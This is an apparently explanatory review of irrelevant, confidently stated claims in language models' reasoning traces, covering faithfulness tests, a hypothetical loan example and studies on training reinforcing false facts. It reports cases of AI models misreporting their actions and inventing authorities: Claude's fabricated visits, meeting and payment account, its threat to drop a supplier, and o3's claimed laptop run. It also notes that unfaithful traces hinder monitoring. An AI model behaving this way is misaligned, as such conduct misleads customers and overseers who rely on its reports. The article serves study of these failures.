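# Irrelevant but confident factual claims in language models' reasoning traces

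## What counts as an irrelevant claim in a reasoning trace

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It can answer a question directly or write out a series of steps first. This text is the model's reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Some sentences in a trace have no apparent role in reaching the answer. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle may state as fact that Pythagoras came from Samos, then carry on with the arithmetic. The question wasn't about Pythagoras, and where he came from doesn't affect the perimeter.

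An irrelevant claim matters more when the answer is a decision about a person than when it is the solution to a geometry problem, because the trace is often the only account anyone has of why the model answered as it did. Researchers also rely on these accounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought with a language model's help, and estimated that 21.7% of them base a central claim on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's internal computation. Among the medical papers the share was 40%, but that is only 14 of 35 papers.

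### How a model writes a trace

The model produces a trace one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes the question and all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same process produces the final answer. It does not label sentences as premises or asides, so it produces the remark about Samos the same way it produces the theorem.

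In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) give the example of the word "aha", which appears in DeepSeek R1's traces. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but when the model outputs the word, the only change in its next forward pass is one more token in the input.

The older way to get a trace is to ask for one. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) opened the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. In one of their questions, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to give the share of all Huhulians with four or more, and in its trace it multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. Prompted traces like this one are short, which leaves little room for digression. Theirs averaged four sentences, and 89%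 had between three and six.

Developers now also train models to write traces unprompted. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the procedure, using R1 as their example. Developers collect problems with checkable answers, have the model attempt each one several times, and run a separate program that checks the final answer. Training then makes the attempts that ended correctly more probable and the others less probable. Because the program doesn't check the steps, training rewards a correct answer even if its trace is full of digressions. R1's traces often run for pages, even on simple problems.

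Developers sometimes shape traces for the reader's benefit. An early version of R1 often mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to reduce this in the model it released. OpenAI hid the trace of its o1 model and sometimes showed users a cleaned-up summary instead. A stated rationale, the reasons a model gives for an answer, can appear in the trace or in the reply, and the two may differ.

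### Why the text need not report the computation

A trace may not be an accurate record of what the model computed, even though it reads like someone working a problem out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined features for ordinary addition with something closer to a lookup table, with entries like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When it had to describe how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added digit by digit and carried the one.

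Lanham and colleagues note that although the trace comes before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". The model might have given the same answer without the trace. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In their tests, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

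Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reports what actually produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues quote the usual wording from Jacovi and Goldberg, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it satisfies a human reader, regardless of what happened inside the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

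Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions, and their triangle problem helps show what each one requires. The triangle's legs are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

- The steps should be causally relevant. If one can turn a step into its opposite and the answer stays put, the step was idle.
- The answer should causally depend on the steps. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32. A model that copies the 32 without mentioning the hint has written steps that are not the reason for its answer.
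- The account should be complete, in that it leaves out no critical cause.
- It should be sound, which means that it follows correct standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues are less strict about this one, since a model that reasons badly can still report its bad reasoning faithfully.

Taken literally, causal relevance requires every claim in a trace to affect the answer, and hardly any long trace would pass. Changing "Samos" to "Athens" would not change the perimeter, so that one clause would make the whole trace unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a looser standard, which requires the prompt to influence the answer through the trace rather than bypass it. A trace with an irrelevant clause can still meet this standard if the prompt influences the answer through the other steps. This seems the better standard for judging a whole trace, though the stricter one is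 still useful for finding irrelevant sentences.

Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some researchers also doubt that traces mean anything to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that traces improve performance but denies that end users can rely on what the words appear to mean, and Kambhampati and colleagues argue much the same. This may go too far, given how much the answers to those algebra problems depended on the trace, although a model can depend on a text without using it as a reader would. Still, the doubt is a good reason to distinguish how a sentence bears on the answer for a reader from how it affects the model's answer.

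### Four tests

Four tests pick out the irrelevant claims in a trace.

1. The sentence states a fact, something true or false about the world.
2. The input does not contain the fact, and the fact does not follow from what the input does contain.
3. Nobody requested it.
4. The conclusion does not depend on it.

An inserted claim is a statement of fact that the model itself introduces, one that goes beyond the input and answers no request. Many inserted claims are useful. For example, a model needs a few to work out whether Oslo or Helsinki lies further south. The test of dependence separates useful inserted claims from irrelevant ones.

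The test of fact is the easy one. "I need the hypotenuse" is a plan and "hmm" is a noise, so neither is a claim. The input includes everything the model received, such as instructions, attached documents and search results. That 25 and 144 make 169 follows from the triangle problem, so it is not an inserted claim. The wrong answer options in *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in language models, show why the input and the conclusion need separate tests. An "unfounded statement" goes beyond the paragraph the model is given, while an "irrelevant fact" appears in the paragraph but has no causal link to the question. An irrelevant inserted claim both goes beyond the input and has no bearing on the conclusion.

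People will disagree mostly about dependence. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define it precisely in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* by turning the trace into a graph. For each step, and for the answer, they look for a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question, and draw an arrow from that set to it. A step is "answer-reaching" if a chain of arrows leads from it to the answer, and "off-path" otherwise. The remark about Samos is off-path, but the category is wider than irrelevance because it also includes redundant support. Suppose the model computes the 13 and then adds that 5, 12 and 13 are a well-known triple. The perimeter needs only one of these steps, so the other is off-path even though it also supports the answer.

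One can also apply the negation test of Barez and colleagues to the argument itself, without involving a model. It then identifies relevant claims that deletion would miss. For example, a trace about a loan might say "the payslips are genuine". Readers wouldn't notice if this sentence were deleted, because they already assume it's true. But if the payslips were fake, the case for lending would fail, so the claim is relevant. Asking whether the conclusion would be just as well supported if the claim were false is therefore a safer test of dependence.

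Experimenters who need irrelevant sentences usually have to create them and insert them into traces themselves; these are called planted claims. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) in effect turns the test of dependence into instructions for a model, which has to write a sentence that is mathematically true, fits smoothly between the surrounding steps, and contributes nothing to the solution. Experimenters can use planted claims to learn what a model does with an irrelevant sentence, but not how often models produce such sentences on their own.

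### What makes a claim confident

An inserted claim is confident if the model states it without hedging and does not withdraw it later in the trace. This definition depends only on wording, so a confident claim may be false, and the model may assign it a low probability.

Suppose a model has written "The town hall dates from" and assigns 1820 a probability of 30%, with the rest spread over a dozen other years. If the software happens to pick 1820, the sentence reads exactly as it would have if the probability had been 99%. Experimenters can sometimes measure these probabilities. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a study of how models revise conclusions when new facts arrive, records the probability of the model's chosen answer and, separately, that of the correct answer. This is harder for a sentence in the middle of a trace, because its probability combines the probability of the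 fact with that of the particular phrasing.

A claim's tone doesn't reliably indicate whether it is true, either. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) planted claims that were deliberately worded to sound confident. It had a model fabricate theorems and lemmas that looked helpful but were completely false, with openings such as "I know that" or "I remember that".

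Going by wording has a practical advantage: the reader of a trace has the text and usually nothing else.

### Relevance and influence

A claim is logically relevant if its truth would support or weaken the conclusion, which one can judge without running the model. A claim has causal influence if removing or altering it changes the probability of the model's answer. To test this, one can cut the claim from the trace, have the model answer from what remains, and compare the probabilities.

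A relevant fact can fail to change a model's answer even when the model labels its relevance correctly. Sadhu and colleagues gave models a set of general rules and a conclusion that followed from them, then added facts, some of which defeated the conclusion. The facts came in the prompt, so this is not evidence about inserted claims. After each fact, they asked whether the conclusion still held, and then whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference. When GPT-5-mini, a compact OpenAI model, had accepted the conclusion and was then given a defeating fact, it labelled the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. The order of the questions may have raised the labelling figure, since most of the models that the experimenters re-ran with the order reversed did far worse at labelling.

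A hypothetical loan decision shows all four combinations of relevance and influence. A bank gives a model an application and asks it to approve or decline based on the applicant's ability to repay. According to the application, the applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 900 a month on other debts, would pay 300 a month on this one, has missed no payments in eleven years, works for the furniture chain Halden, and lives in the Northgate district. The model answers "decline" with a probability of 80%. Its trace contains four inserted claims, all stated without hedging and all assumed to be true.

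| | Removing the claim changes the probability of "decline" | Removing the claim leaves it at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Bears on ability to repay** | "Halden is closing a third of its shops this year." (falls to 55%) | "Borrowers with ten clean years rarely default." |
| **No bearing on ability to repay** | "Northgate grew up around the city's oldest mosque." (falls to 60%) | "The word 'credit' comes from the Latin for 'believe'." |

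The shop closures are a reason in the ordinary sense because they threaten the applicant's income and the model is less likely to decline the application without them. A bank official could dispute or check the claim, and checking it would be worthwhile.

The remark about clean records is also relevant, and it counts in the applicant's favour. A reader may welcome it as a sign that the model has weighed both sides. But removing the sentence doesn't change the probability. It is a decorative step, which reads as reasoning but has almost no causal influence on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) aims to measure such steps. The note on Latin has no influence either, but no reader would mistake it for a reason.

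The remaining claim, about where the mosque stands, has no bearing on whether the applicant can afford 300 a month, and a person skimming the trace would take it for background detail. But the model declines less often without it, which suggests that the sentence is a proxy for the applicant's religion, a protected characteristic that the bank never asked the model to weigh.

The removal test measures the influence of a sentence, but even a result of zero would not have ruled out the influence of the sentence's subject. Northgate is in the application whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose that cutting the sentence had left the probability at 80%. The address could still have been pushing the model towards "decline" all along, and could have prompted the remark about the mosque as well. In that case, cutting the remark would not remove the address's influence. To find out, an auditor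 would have to change the address in the application and let the model write a new trace.

Liu and colleagues define a quantity that comes close to capturing what went wrong with the mosque. They work with mutual information, which is roughly how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write q for the question, Y for the answer, A for all the steps in the trace, and σ(Y) for the steps that suffice to justify the answer. Then

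I(Y; A∖σ(Y) | q, σ(Y))

is the information that the answer draws from all the other steps once the question and the sufficient steps are known. If the model relied only on the reasons that justify its answer, the value would be near zero, and an irrelevant but influential sentence pushes it up. Unfortunately a perfectly respectable step can do so as well, if it supports the answer only by way of a later step and the model also draws on it directly. A high value is a sign that something beyond the immediate reasons is at work, and one still has to go and look for what it is.

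### Hard cases

Background for the reader is the most common difficult case. Suppose the loan trace contains the sentence "Lenders call this figure the debt-to-income ratio". This is a fact that the application does not contain and the bank did not ask for, and the decision would be the same if lenders called the figure something else. The sentence is therefore an irrelevant claim, even though it helps a reader who wants to look the term up. Calling it irrelevant is not a criticism. If the bank had asked for an explanation that a customer could follow, the sentence would have been part of what it requested and would not count as irrelevant. Background may also help the model through factual priming, in which writing down related facts helps a model recall the one it needs. Such a claim is irrelevant and influential, like the one about the mosque, and it is harmless.

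A model can also check a fact and then drop it, in one of two ways. In "The applicant has a second mortgage; no, the application lists none", the model takes the fact back, so the claim is no longer confident. In "Rents in Northgate rose last year, but that does not matter here", the model sets the fact aside as a reason but still asserts it, so the claim about rents is still both confident and irrelevant. Only running the model can show whether the fact really had no influence on its answer.

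A true fact may also support a side point. "Interest rates rose in March" supports "the same loan would have cost less in February", but nothing further follows from either, so both are irrelevant to the decision to decline. Liu and colleagues call this an off-path detour and note that a model can genuinely follow one, in which case the trace is faithful but inefficient. If the bank had also asked for a suggested interest rate, the March rise might well be relevant to that. Relevance depends on the conclusion, so whoever applies the test has to specify the conclusion first.

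The hardest claims to classify are those that are relevant only under a premise the model never states. For example, "Northgate's default rate is twice the city average" is relevant to this applicant only if it is acceptable to judge residents by their district. A charitable reader would supply that premise and treat the statistic as a weak reason, but a strict reader would not. Almost any claim can be made relevant by adding a premise, so readers need a limit on which premises they supply. A workable rule is to write down the missing premise and check whether the instructions, or the plain sense of the task, already supply it. If they do, the claim is relevant. If the bank has told the model to ignore where people live, the claim is irrelevant under those instructions, and the missing premise is the main concern. The claim about the mosque would also need an unstated premise, one that few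 people would want to put in writing.

### Hallucination, repetition, omission and distraction

A hallucinated fact is a false statement presented as fact, whether relevant or not. Some irrelevant claims are hallucinated, but many are true, so a fact-checker would find no error in the sentence about the mosque in the loan trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* inserts false theorems and unrelated text as separate kinds of step. The theorems had to look useful for the problem, while the unrelated steps began a train of thought on another topic.

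A model that restates the question or one of its own earlier steps adds no new fact, so the restatement is not an inserted claim. If the model adds a new detail while restating, only that detail counts as an inserted claim.

A trace can also omit a reason that affected the answer. The model that copied the false total of 32, for example, left out the hint that produced its answer. How serious such omissions are is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words compresses the underlying reasoning, so a trace that omits a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. That distinction may not help someone trying to supervise a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors. An irrelevant claim and an omission can also occur together. If the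 address drove the loan decision and the trace never gives it as a reason, the sentence about the mosque is the only visible sign of what the model left out.

Irrelevant claims that a model inserts into its reasoning trace are easy to confuse with distraction by irrelevant material in the prompt, the related phenomenon that researchers have measured best. A model has some reason to treat a statement in the prompt as meant for use, because the person asking supplied it. It has no such reason to use a claim it inserted itself, so rates of distraction by prompt material do not apply to inserted claims.

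The best-known measurement tested models that are now old. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of school arithmetic problems with an added statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model in the study, and the largest drop was over 65%, for Phi-3-mini.

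*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so the rerun used 945 new ones in the same style. The earlier drop in accuracy reappeared on the full set. GPT-5.5 then checked the added statements and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The post again explains the drop by the unstated premise that nobody would mention the small kiwis unless they wanted them left out. This is persuasive, though a language model used as a filter may favour statements that language models find easy to dismiss. Perhaps more important, the two models that audited the statements often disagreed about which were irrelevant. One kept 12% of them and the other 36%, with a kappa of 0.32,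 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Sadhu and colleagues avoid the problem by designing a task in which some information is certain to be irrelevant. In one part of their August 2026 study, categories with nonsense names form a tree, properties pass down the branches, and the model has to judge whether a given member has a given property. The model then receives an update about a sibling branch, which cannot affect the answer. They measured how often a model changed its answer to a wrong one after such an update. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so 36.2% of the time on easy items and 31.9% on hard ones, compared with 0.9% and 1.2% for GPT-5.1. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is accurate, however. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B made such a change only about 5% of the time, but on the hard items it was right after only 31.1% of the irrelevant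 updates, mostly because it kept wrong answers it had already given.

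## The forms such claims take

Models also introduce factual claims that weren't in the prompt. How a reader could check such a claim depends on its subject. For example, a reader could look up a claim about a waterfall in an encyclopaedia, but not a model's claim to have visited a supplier.

Strictly speaking, a claim is an inserted claim only if it appears in a reasoning trace. Several of the best-known cases, however, come from replies or messages to other people. These cases show what kinds of facts models make up, but they are weaker evidence about what traces contain.

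### True and false facts about the subject

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, reproduce the full trace of a model that correctly named Goat Island as the island between the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. Near the start, the model writes "I know that Niagara Falls is actually a group of three waterfalls" and lists the Horseshoe, American and Bridal Veil Falls. The claim is true and confidently worded, but the answer doesn't depend on Bridal Veil Falls, because Goat Island would separate the other two without it. Such trivia may still help a model find its answer, as the list of Nepal's kings in the next section suggests.

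Near the end, the same trace contains two false claims. The model writes that people sometimes refer to the island as part of the "Niagara National Forests", but no such forests exist, and the island is in a state park. It then writes that the Niagara Falls Suspension Bridge connects to Goat Island, but the bridge of that name crossed the gorge downstream, between the United States and Canada. Neither claim would support the answer even if it were true.

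The trace also contains a more useful mistake. The model first guesses that the two largest waterfalls are "probably" the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then writes "No wait" and replaces Bridal Veil with American. The guess bears directly on the question, and it isn't a confident claim because the model hedges and then withdraws it.

### The model's own actions and experience

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions stated that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

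While arguing with Andon Labs about restocking on the night of 31 March, Claude claimed to have visited an address "in person" to sign their first contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude made both claims in messages to other people. Both contradicted its instructions, so a reader with those instructions could have spotted the error without checking anything else.

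The promise of delivery was false but relevant, since a customer might have waited for it. The detail about the tie had no bearing on anyone's order. Earlier in the month, Claude had also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, a false claim that was highly relevant to their orders.

Transluce, a research lab, reported a similar case in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model claimed in its replies to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop. Parts of such a claim can be relevant while others are not. If a model writes that it ran a program and got 7, the run would be evidence for 7 if it had happened, but the make of the machine would not be.

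A model's false claims about its own actions are easy to believe because they would often be true of a person doing the same job. Shopkeepers visit suppliers, and programmers run code on laptops. A web search can't expose these claims. Checking them requires a record of what the model did, such as a log of the tools it used, which most readers don't have.

### Recited text

In a message to Andon Labs, Claude claimed to have signed the contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The address is only a fragment of recited text, which the model had presumably seen many times in training. The section on decisions covers a longer case, in which a wargame agent recited film text as its reasoning.

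Recitation is usually hard to prove because a reader has to recognise the source, but almost anyone can recognise the Simpsons' address. A line of fiction makes no claim about the real world as long as it stays fiction, but Claude put the address into an account of its own business dealings. That made the sentence both recited text and a claim about the model's experience, and a reader could catch it as either.

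### Invented authorities

The argument about restocking began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claude described a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed, and when a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to find another restocking service.

The following day, after staff had questioned the promised deliveries, Claude's internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, security had told Claude that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Claude then gave staff the same explanation. Of all the shop's false claims, this one was the closest to a claim in a reasoning trace, because Claude kept the notes for its own later use.

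The claim was relevant to what the staff wanted to know, because a real meeting would have explained the odd behaviour. Claude stopped claiming to be a person after giving the invented meeting as an explanation, but Anthropic reports that it does not know what triggered the confusion or how the model recovered. Nobody ran the model again without the note, so the note's effect is unknown.

Invented authorities can also make other claims look relevant. Suppose the bank in the loan example has told the model to ignore where people live, and the model writes that "bank policy treats Northgate as high risk". If that policy existed, the district would be relevant to the loan decision. A reader who checks the trace for missing premises will find none, because the model has supplied the premise. The reader can catch the error only by checking whether the policy is real.

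### Wrong dates

In late 2025, users of Google's Gemini 3 found that it treated the current year as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the writer asked the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The model concluded in its reasoning trace that "I must treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then edited the text for flow and clarity, which didn't depend on the year. The mistake would have mattered much more if the writer had asked for a fact-check.

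It's hard to tell how confident this claim was, because confidence here depends on wording and Google shows users a lightly summarised version of the trace. The quoted sentence opens with "It seems", but that hedge may come from the summary rather than the model's own text.

A better-known case appeared in the model's replies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 that it was 2025, and the model insisted that it was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) dates the exchange to the day before the model's release on 18 November. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Karpathy showed the model news articles and images, which it dismissed as fabricated. In Karpathy's words, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year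 2025* adds that the model at first had no internet access and apologised once it could look up the date.

The date was in dispute in this exchange, so the model's claims about it were false but relevant. The exchange also shows one false claim leading to others. Once the model had written that it was 2024, it needed an explanation for every article from 2025, and it supplied one each time.

### False facts behind correct answers

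The cases so far are single incidents. Atmakuru and Goyal looked for false claims across many traces that ended in correct answers, to learn what happens when training rewards such traces. As an illustration, they describe a model that correctly names Mount Everest after writing that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. Training that checks only final answers would reward this trace despite its false claims.

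Researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of questions. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and QuALITY contains questions about stories and articles that the models had studied earlier but could not consult while answering. Each set supplied 3,609 training questions, and a model attempted each question eight times.

Atmakuru and Goyal collected false facts from questions that the model had answered correctly on some attempts but not all. For each question, they picked one correct attempt at random, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, searched its trace for a false fact. For the stories, GPT-4.1-mini compared the trace with the original text. For trivia, it proposed three suspicious facts and checked each with a web search, and the researchers kept one that the search showed was false. Vague or unverifiable claims counted as true. One of the researchers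 checked 200 of the trivia facts labelled false by hand and found that 98% were false.

GPT-4.1-mini was told to look for facts "central to how the LLM arrived at its answer", and for trivia it could also include facts the LLM had used to justify its answer, so the search was not designed to find irrelevant claims. The remark about national forests would not fit that description well. The study's facts are therefore mostly hallucinations that at least looked relevant, though the models produced all of them and none was planted.

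To measure whether a model had learned a false fact, Atmakuru and Goyal turned the fact into a multiple-choice question with four options. They marked the false fact as the "right" answer and put the question to snapshots of the model, one from before training and eight saved at equal intervals during it. Let a(j) be 1 if snapshot j picks the false fact and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the last snapshot before the model wrote the fact. The memorisation score is

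m = [a(p+1) + … + a(8)] / (8 − p) − a(p)

which is how often the later snapshots pick the false fact, minus the choice of the one just before. If a model wrote the fact after snapshot 3, and four of the five later snapshots pick it when snapshot 3 had not, the score is 0.8. Averaged over many facts, a score of 0.05 means that the model picks the false facts 5 percentage points more often after writing them.

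The average rise was 5.66 points for the stories and 4.01 for trivia. It was close to zero for false facts from questions that the models never trained on. Every model became less likely to pick false facts from trivia attempts that ended in wrong answers, and the changes for such facts on the stories were small and mixed. These comparisons are good evidence that the reward caused the rise, since the same models had written all the facts.

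A rise of 4 or 5 points is modest, and picking a false fact from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. But they also found that, after the relevant training step, the probability of generating the false fact in answer to the original question rose sharply. When they offered "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the false fact. The effect lasted through a second round of training on the same questions.

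The pattern was strongest for the hardest questions, probably because the training method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If only one attempt in eight is correct, training strongly reinforces that attempt, along with everything in its trace.

### Withdrawn facts and facts left standing

Models often correct themselves in a trace, as the model answering the Niagara question did. A reader can disregard a withdrawn claim, and Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether it still affects training.

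They used only the trivia traces, because the models seldom corrected themselves in the story traces. In each trace, GPT-4.1-mini had to find three false facts that the reasoning model later revised, corrected or replaced, and three that it stated once and didn't change. The experimenters again checked the facts by web search and kept one false fact of each kind. The instructions illustrated a withdrawal with a model that calls Mars the first planet in the Solar System, then writes "No, wait, it is the Earth". This correction is also wrong, so the claim that replaces a withdrawn one may also be false.

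Training reinforced withdrawn facts and facts left standing almost equally. Across the six models, the average score was about 3.8 points for withdrawn facts and 3.9 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. A hand check of 200 claims found that the labels were 87% accurate for withdrawn facts and 91% accurate for the others. At these error rates, mislabelling could hide only a small part of a real gap between the two averages.

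So the model learned the false fact even when the trace included a retraction that would protect a reader. Irrelevance may well not prevent this learning either, since the reward did not depend on whether the answer needed the fact. Training should therefore reinforce a false aside in a successful trace as much as a false premise. This is an inference, because the search for "central" facts would have skipped most asides.

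### Why anecdotes cannot give a rate

Atmakuru and Goyal also had each sentence labelled for false facts in 200 correct traces per model for each set of questions. The share of sentences containing one was between 44% and 55% for the stories and between 27% and 46% for trivia.

These are rates of falsehood, so they leave out true but irrelevant remarks and include false statements that the answer needed. They may also overstate how common falsehood is in general. The sample excluded questions that a model always got right. For the stories, a sentence counted as false if the text did not support it, even if it was true of the world. For trivia, the labelling model had no web search at this stage, so the 98% accuracy of the earlier facts doesn't apply.

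Single incidents can't show how common such claims are, because nobody knows how many uneventful traces there were for each one reported. Ten reports of a model insisting on the wrong year would be far more alarming if they came from a hundred conversations than from a hundred million. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum discussion of Gemini's traces, wrote that the traces "often" look like this. That suggests the newsletter case wasn't isolated, but we can't tell from "often" how many traces were odd or how many the commenter had read.

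Anecdotes also distort how common each form seems. People share the blazer claim and the argument about 2024 because they are false and funny. Hardly anyone would share a trace that mentions Bridal Veil Falls, so true trivia could be the most common form and still be almost absent from the reports. The reports also describe models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

A proper count would use traces chosen without regard to their content and apply the tests of fact, input, request and dependence to every claim in them. The researcher would also have to choose whether to count per answer or per claim. OpenAI explains in the system card for o3, the safety document that accompanies the model, that o3 tends to make more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. Such a model could look worse per answer but no worse per claim.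 Judging dependence would be even harder, given how often the two models that audited the rerun of Apple's arithmetic test disagreed about what was irrelevant.

Wrong dates are easier to study systematically because everyone agrees on the right answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has models complete fixed prompts, such as a month and a weekday followed by "Current year:". This means the number of attempts is known and other researchers can repeat them. But these prompts measure which year a model gives when asked, not how often it brings up the wrong year on its own.

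## Why models produce them

Most research on reasoning traces is about why writing one improves the answer. Few researchers have studied why traces contain irrelevant claims, so the evidence on causes is mostly indirect. An explanation has to cover both why such a claim is a likely continuation of the trace and why training has not made it less likely.

### Association between topics

The simplest candidate explanation is that models associate subjects that often appear together in their training text. For example, introductions to Pythagoras's theorem often mention that he came from Samos. Once the theorem appears in a trace, a clause about Samos is a fairly probable continuation, even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

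*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy with human memory. According to a 1975 theory by the psychologists Collins and Loftus, processing one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve. The paper's experiments don't measure any such effect inside a model.

Few of the traces examined for simple factual questions contained step-by-step derivations. The models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search, although they had no search tool in these tests. The search plans look like a habit left over from training, and models may state some irrelevant facts for the same reason.

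Association helps predict which asides a model will write. A geometry problem should lead to Samos, Pythagoras's birthplace, more often than to Nepal. But association doesn't explain why a model trained to answer questions writes asides at all. One possible reason is that some of them help it answer.

### Why simple questions benefit from a trace

A model can have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon and Yona (2026) report that the most advanced models have encoded nearly all the facts they were tested on but struggle to recall many of them. The underlying paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), considers three ways a reasoning trace might help. It might make the model's answers more varied, so that one of them is right by chance. It might let the model work out an answer it never stored by combining facts it did store. Or it might help the model find a stored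 fact that the question alone fails to bring up. The paper concludes that this last effect matters most.

Gekhman and colleagues studied this with three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the open model Qwen3-32B. They compared each model's two modes, which share the same stored knowledge. The models had to answer two sets of 1,000 questions from memory. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, contains realistic factual questions, 90% of which need only one fact. The other, drawn from EntityQuestions, follows four templates, which ask for a product's manufacturer, an artist's music label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

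They measured success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, for example, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high k, the measure shows whether the model can reach the correct answer at all.

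Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap between pass@k with and without reasoning often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have closed at high k.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over every k from 1 to 100, giving more weight to higher values:

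Ω = Σ k · [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k

Ω was larger for less capable models, which suggests that they have more stored knowledge they can't recall directly. It was no larger for questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from better recall. These results don't show whether the words in the trace matter or only its length.

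### Extra computation from extra text

A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. If it writes 500 tokens before the answer, it gets 500 extra rounds of computation, regardless of the tokens' content. An irrelevant sentence could therefore help by giving the model more computation.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash. They replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. With real traces, accuracy was 0.279 and 0.569 on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so the repeated phrase seems to have produced most of the single-attempt gain. Over the whole pass@k curve, however, the repeated phrase did not fully match real traces at any length.

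The model might also do better simply because reasoning is switched on, for example if it saw more training examples in that mode. To check, the experimenters tested a short version with "Let me think." written only once. The long version, which differed only in length, consistently did better.

One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a search. It also answered 2018 with the long dummy trace, but it answered incorrectly with a single "Let me think."

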